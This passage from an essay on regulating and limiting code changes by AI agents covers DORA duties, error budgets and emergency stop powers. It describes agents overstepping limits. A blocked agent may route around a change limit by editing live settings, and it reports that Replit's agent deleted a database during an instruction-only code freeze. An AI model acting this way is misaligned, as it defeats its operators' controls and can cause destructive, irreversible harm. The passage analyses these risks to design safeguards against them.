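- control emergency changes and reassess them afterwards.

These duties apply equally to changes made by agents and by people. MFSA's *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, guidance from Malta's financial regulator, names AI among the new technologies whose risks firms should assess. But Article 17 doesn't settle whether an AI reviewer is independent of an AI author built on the same model. If two departments each ran a copy of that model, the functions would be formally separate but would have the same blind spots.

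Article 17 doesn't limit the number of changes or require an assessment of their combined effect. Two other provisions come closer to requiring one. Article 15(5) requires reports to the firm's management body on IT projects that affect important functions, "individually or in aggregation". Article 22(e) requires firms to analyse patterns in the number and occurrence of incidents. A bank could therefore notice that incidents had doubled, but it could also meet its duties for each of 175,000 changes a year without deciding whether that total was too high.

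A fixed legal limit on the number of changes would be hard to write, because the safe number depends so much on the system and on what counts as one change. A duty to report the number of changes alongside the number of incidents would be more practical. It would let supervisors calculate failure rates and see when the total number of incidents was rising even though the failure rate was falling.

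### The case against limits

Limits on the number of changes delay useful work along with harmful work. If agents propose 200 changes a day and the limit is 150, the queue grows by 50 a day. After 30 days, 1,500 changes are waiting, and a new one waits ten days. If 1% of them are security fixes and nobody gives those priority, 15 known vulnerabilities stay unpatched longer than necessary.

Exempting security fixes from a limit on changes helps, but other changes that prevent outages, such as enlarging a nearly full database, may not look urgent enough to qualify. The more exemptions a company adds, the easier it becomes to use them for ordinary work. Emergency changes made up 3–5% of the total at the firms the FCA studied, but almost 20% at some. The regulator linked emergency changes to old technology, so the higher share may not have been due to evasion. Still, a company whose share of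 emergency changes rises after it introduces a limit should find out why.

A limit on releases also encourages teams to put more into each one, which loses the advantages of small changes. This happened to the banks whose rare updates from OANDA bundled thousands of changes. A pause causes the same problem if teams release all the waiting changes together when it ends. It is safer to test each one again on the current system and release them at the normal rate.

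Work may also move to routes that nobody counts, such as a cloud provider's control panel or a script run directly on the database. At the firms the FCA studied, outside suppliers did more than 30% of development, and most firms didn't track changes by third parties. Agents add to this problem because they can try many routes quickly. If a limit blocks a pull request, an agent that can also edit live settings may reach its goal that way without intending to evade a rule. The company therefore has to count changes in the live system, because changes made by every route end up there, and it should remove any permission whose use it can't record.

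These objections apply much more strongly to a low limit on all changes than to limits on shared components or on overlapping work. If a company's failures come mostly from unrelated mistakes that it can reverse in seconds, a limit may do more harm than good.

### Fixed limits or earned ones?

A fixed cap on total change is simple, and when a computer enforces it, nobody can get it raised by arguing. But it becomes too strict as a company improves its tests or adds independent services, and too loose if its changes become riskier. The alternative is a limit that loosens as the company gathers evidence of reliability.

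The budget formula can set a monthly limit on changes if the company uses a cautious estimate of the failure rate, p. After 1,000 changes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.3%. If each failure lasts five minutes, the 43.2-minute monthly budget then allows 2,880 changes. After 3,000 changes without a failure, the bound falls to 0.1% and the limit rises to 8,640. A single failure among those 3,000 would reduce the limit to about 5,500.

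This method can badly underestimate the risk when changes share a flaw. With a 1% chance of a shared flaw in each batch of 1,000 changes, as in the earlier example, a company would probably make 50,000 changes without a failure. Based on that record, the formula would allow 144,000 changes a month, which would bring about a 76% chance each month of at least one batch with about 100 failures.

The limit should rise slowly and fall quickly, because a latent defect may take months to appear. For components that many services share, it should never exceed a fixed ceiling. A new model, or a new version of the agents' instructions, should start with a low limit, since the old version's record is weak evidence of what mistakes the new one will make.

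Users may not benefit when agents' changes become safer. Google treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum, because a service that greatly exceeds it could have released more features. If agents' changes became ten times safer, a company that followed this rule could make ten times as many, and its users would have as much downtime as before. That may be a fair trade for a video site, but a hospital or a payments network may prefer to keep the extra reliability. In that case, it should tighten its target as its changes improve.

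### Who can stop every agent?

Google notes that an error budget works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop launches. Thurgood's policy sends disagreements about the budget to the chief technology officer. This process is reasonable for a dispute over next month's releases, but too slow when agents are making an outage worse. At 1,000 changes a day, about 42 more would go out during a one-hour discussion.

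Any engineer on call should be able to stop all agents' changes immediately, without asking permission or proving that agents caused the problem, because a mistaken stop usually delays work by only a few hours. Restarting should require approval from someone who isn't judged on how much the company releases, and it should happen gradually, beginning with the least important services.

A stop on agents' changes has to be enforced through permissions. Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze that existed only as an instruction, so the release system should refuse agents' changes and withdraw their credentials. Each long-running job also needs a safe stopping point, because a data conversion that stops halfway can do more harm than one that finishes. People have to be ready to take over any necessary work the agents were doing, such as moving traffic away from broken machines.

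The controls must also keep working during an outage. In November and December 2025, Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs, and only a few people could use the emergency route. The company has since created backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it on 7 April 2026. A company that relies on agents could run a similar drill by switching them all off on a normal working day to see what stops working.
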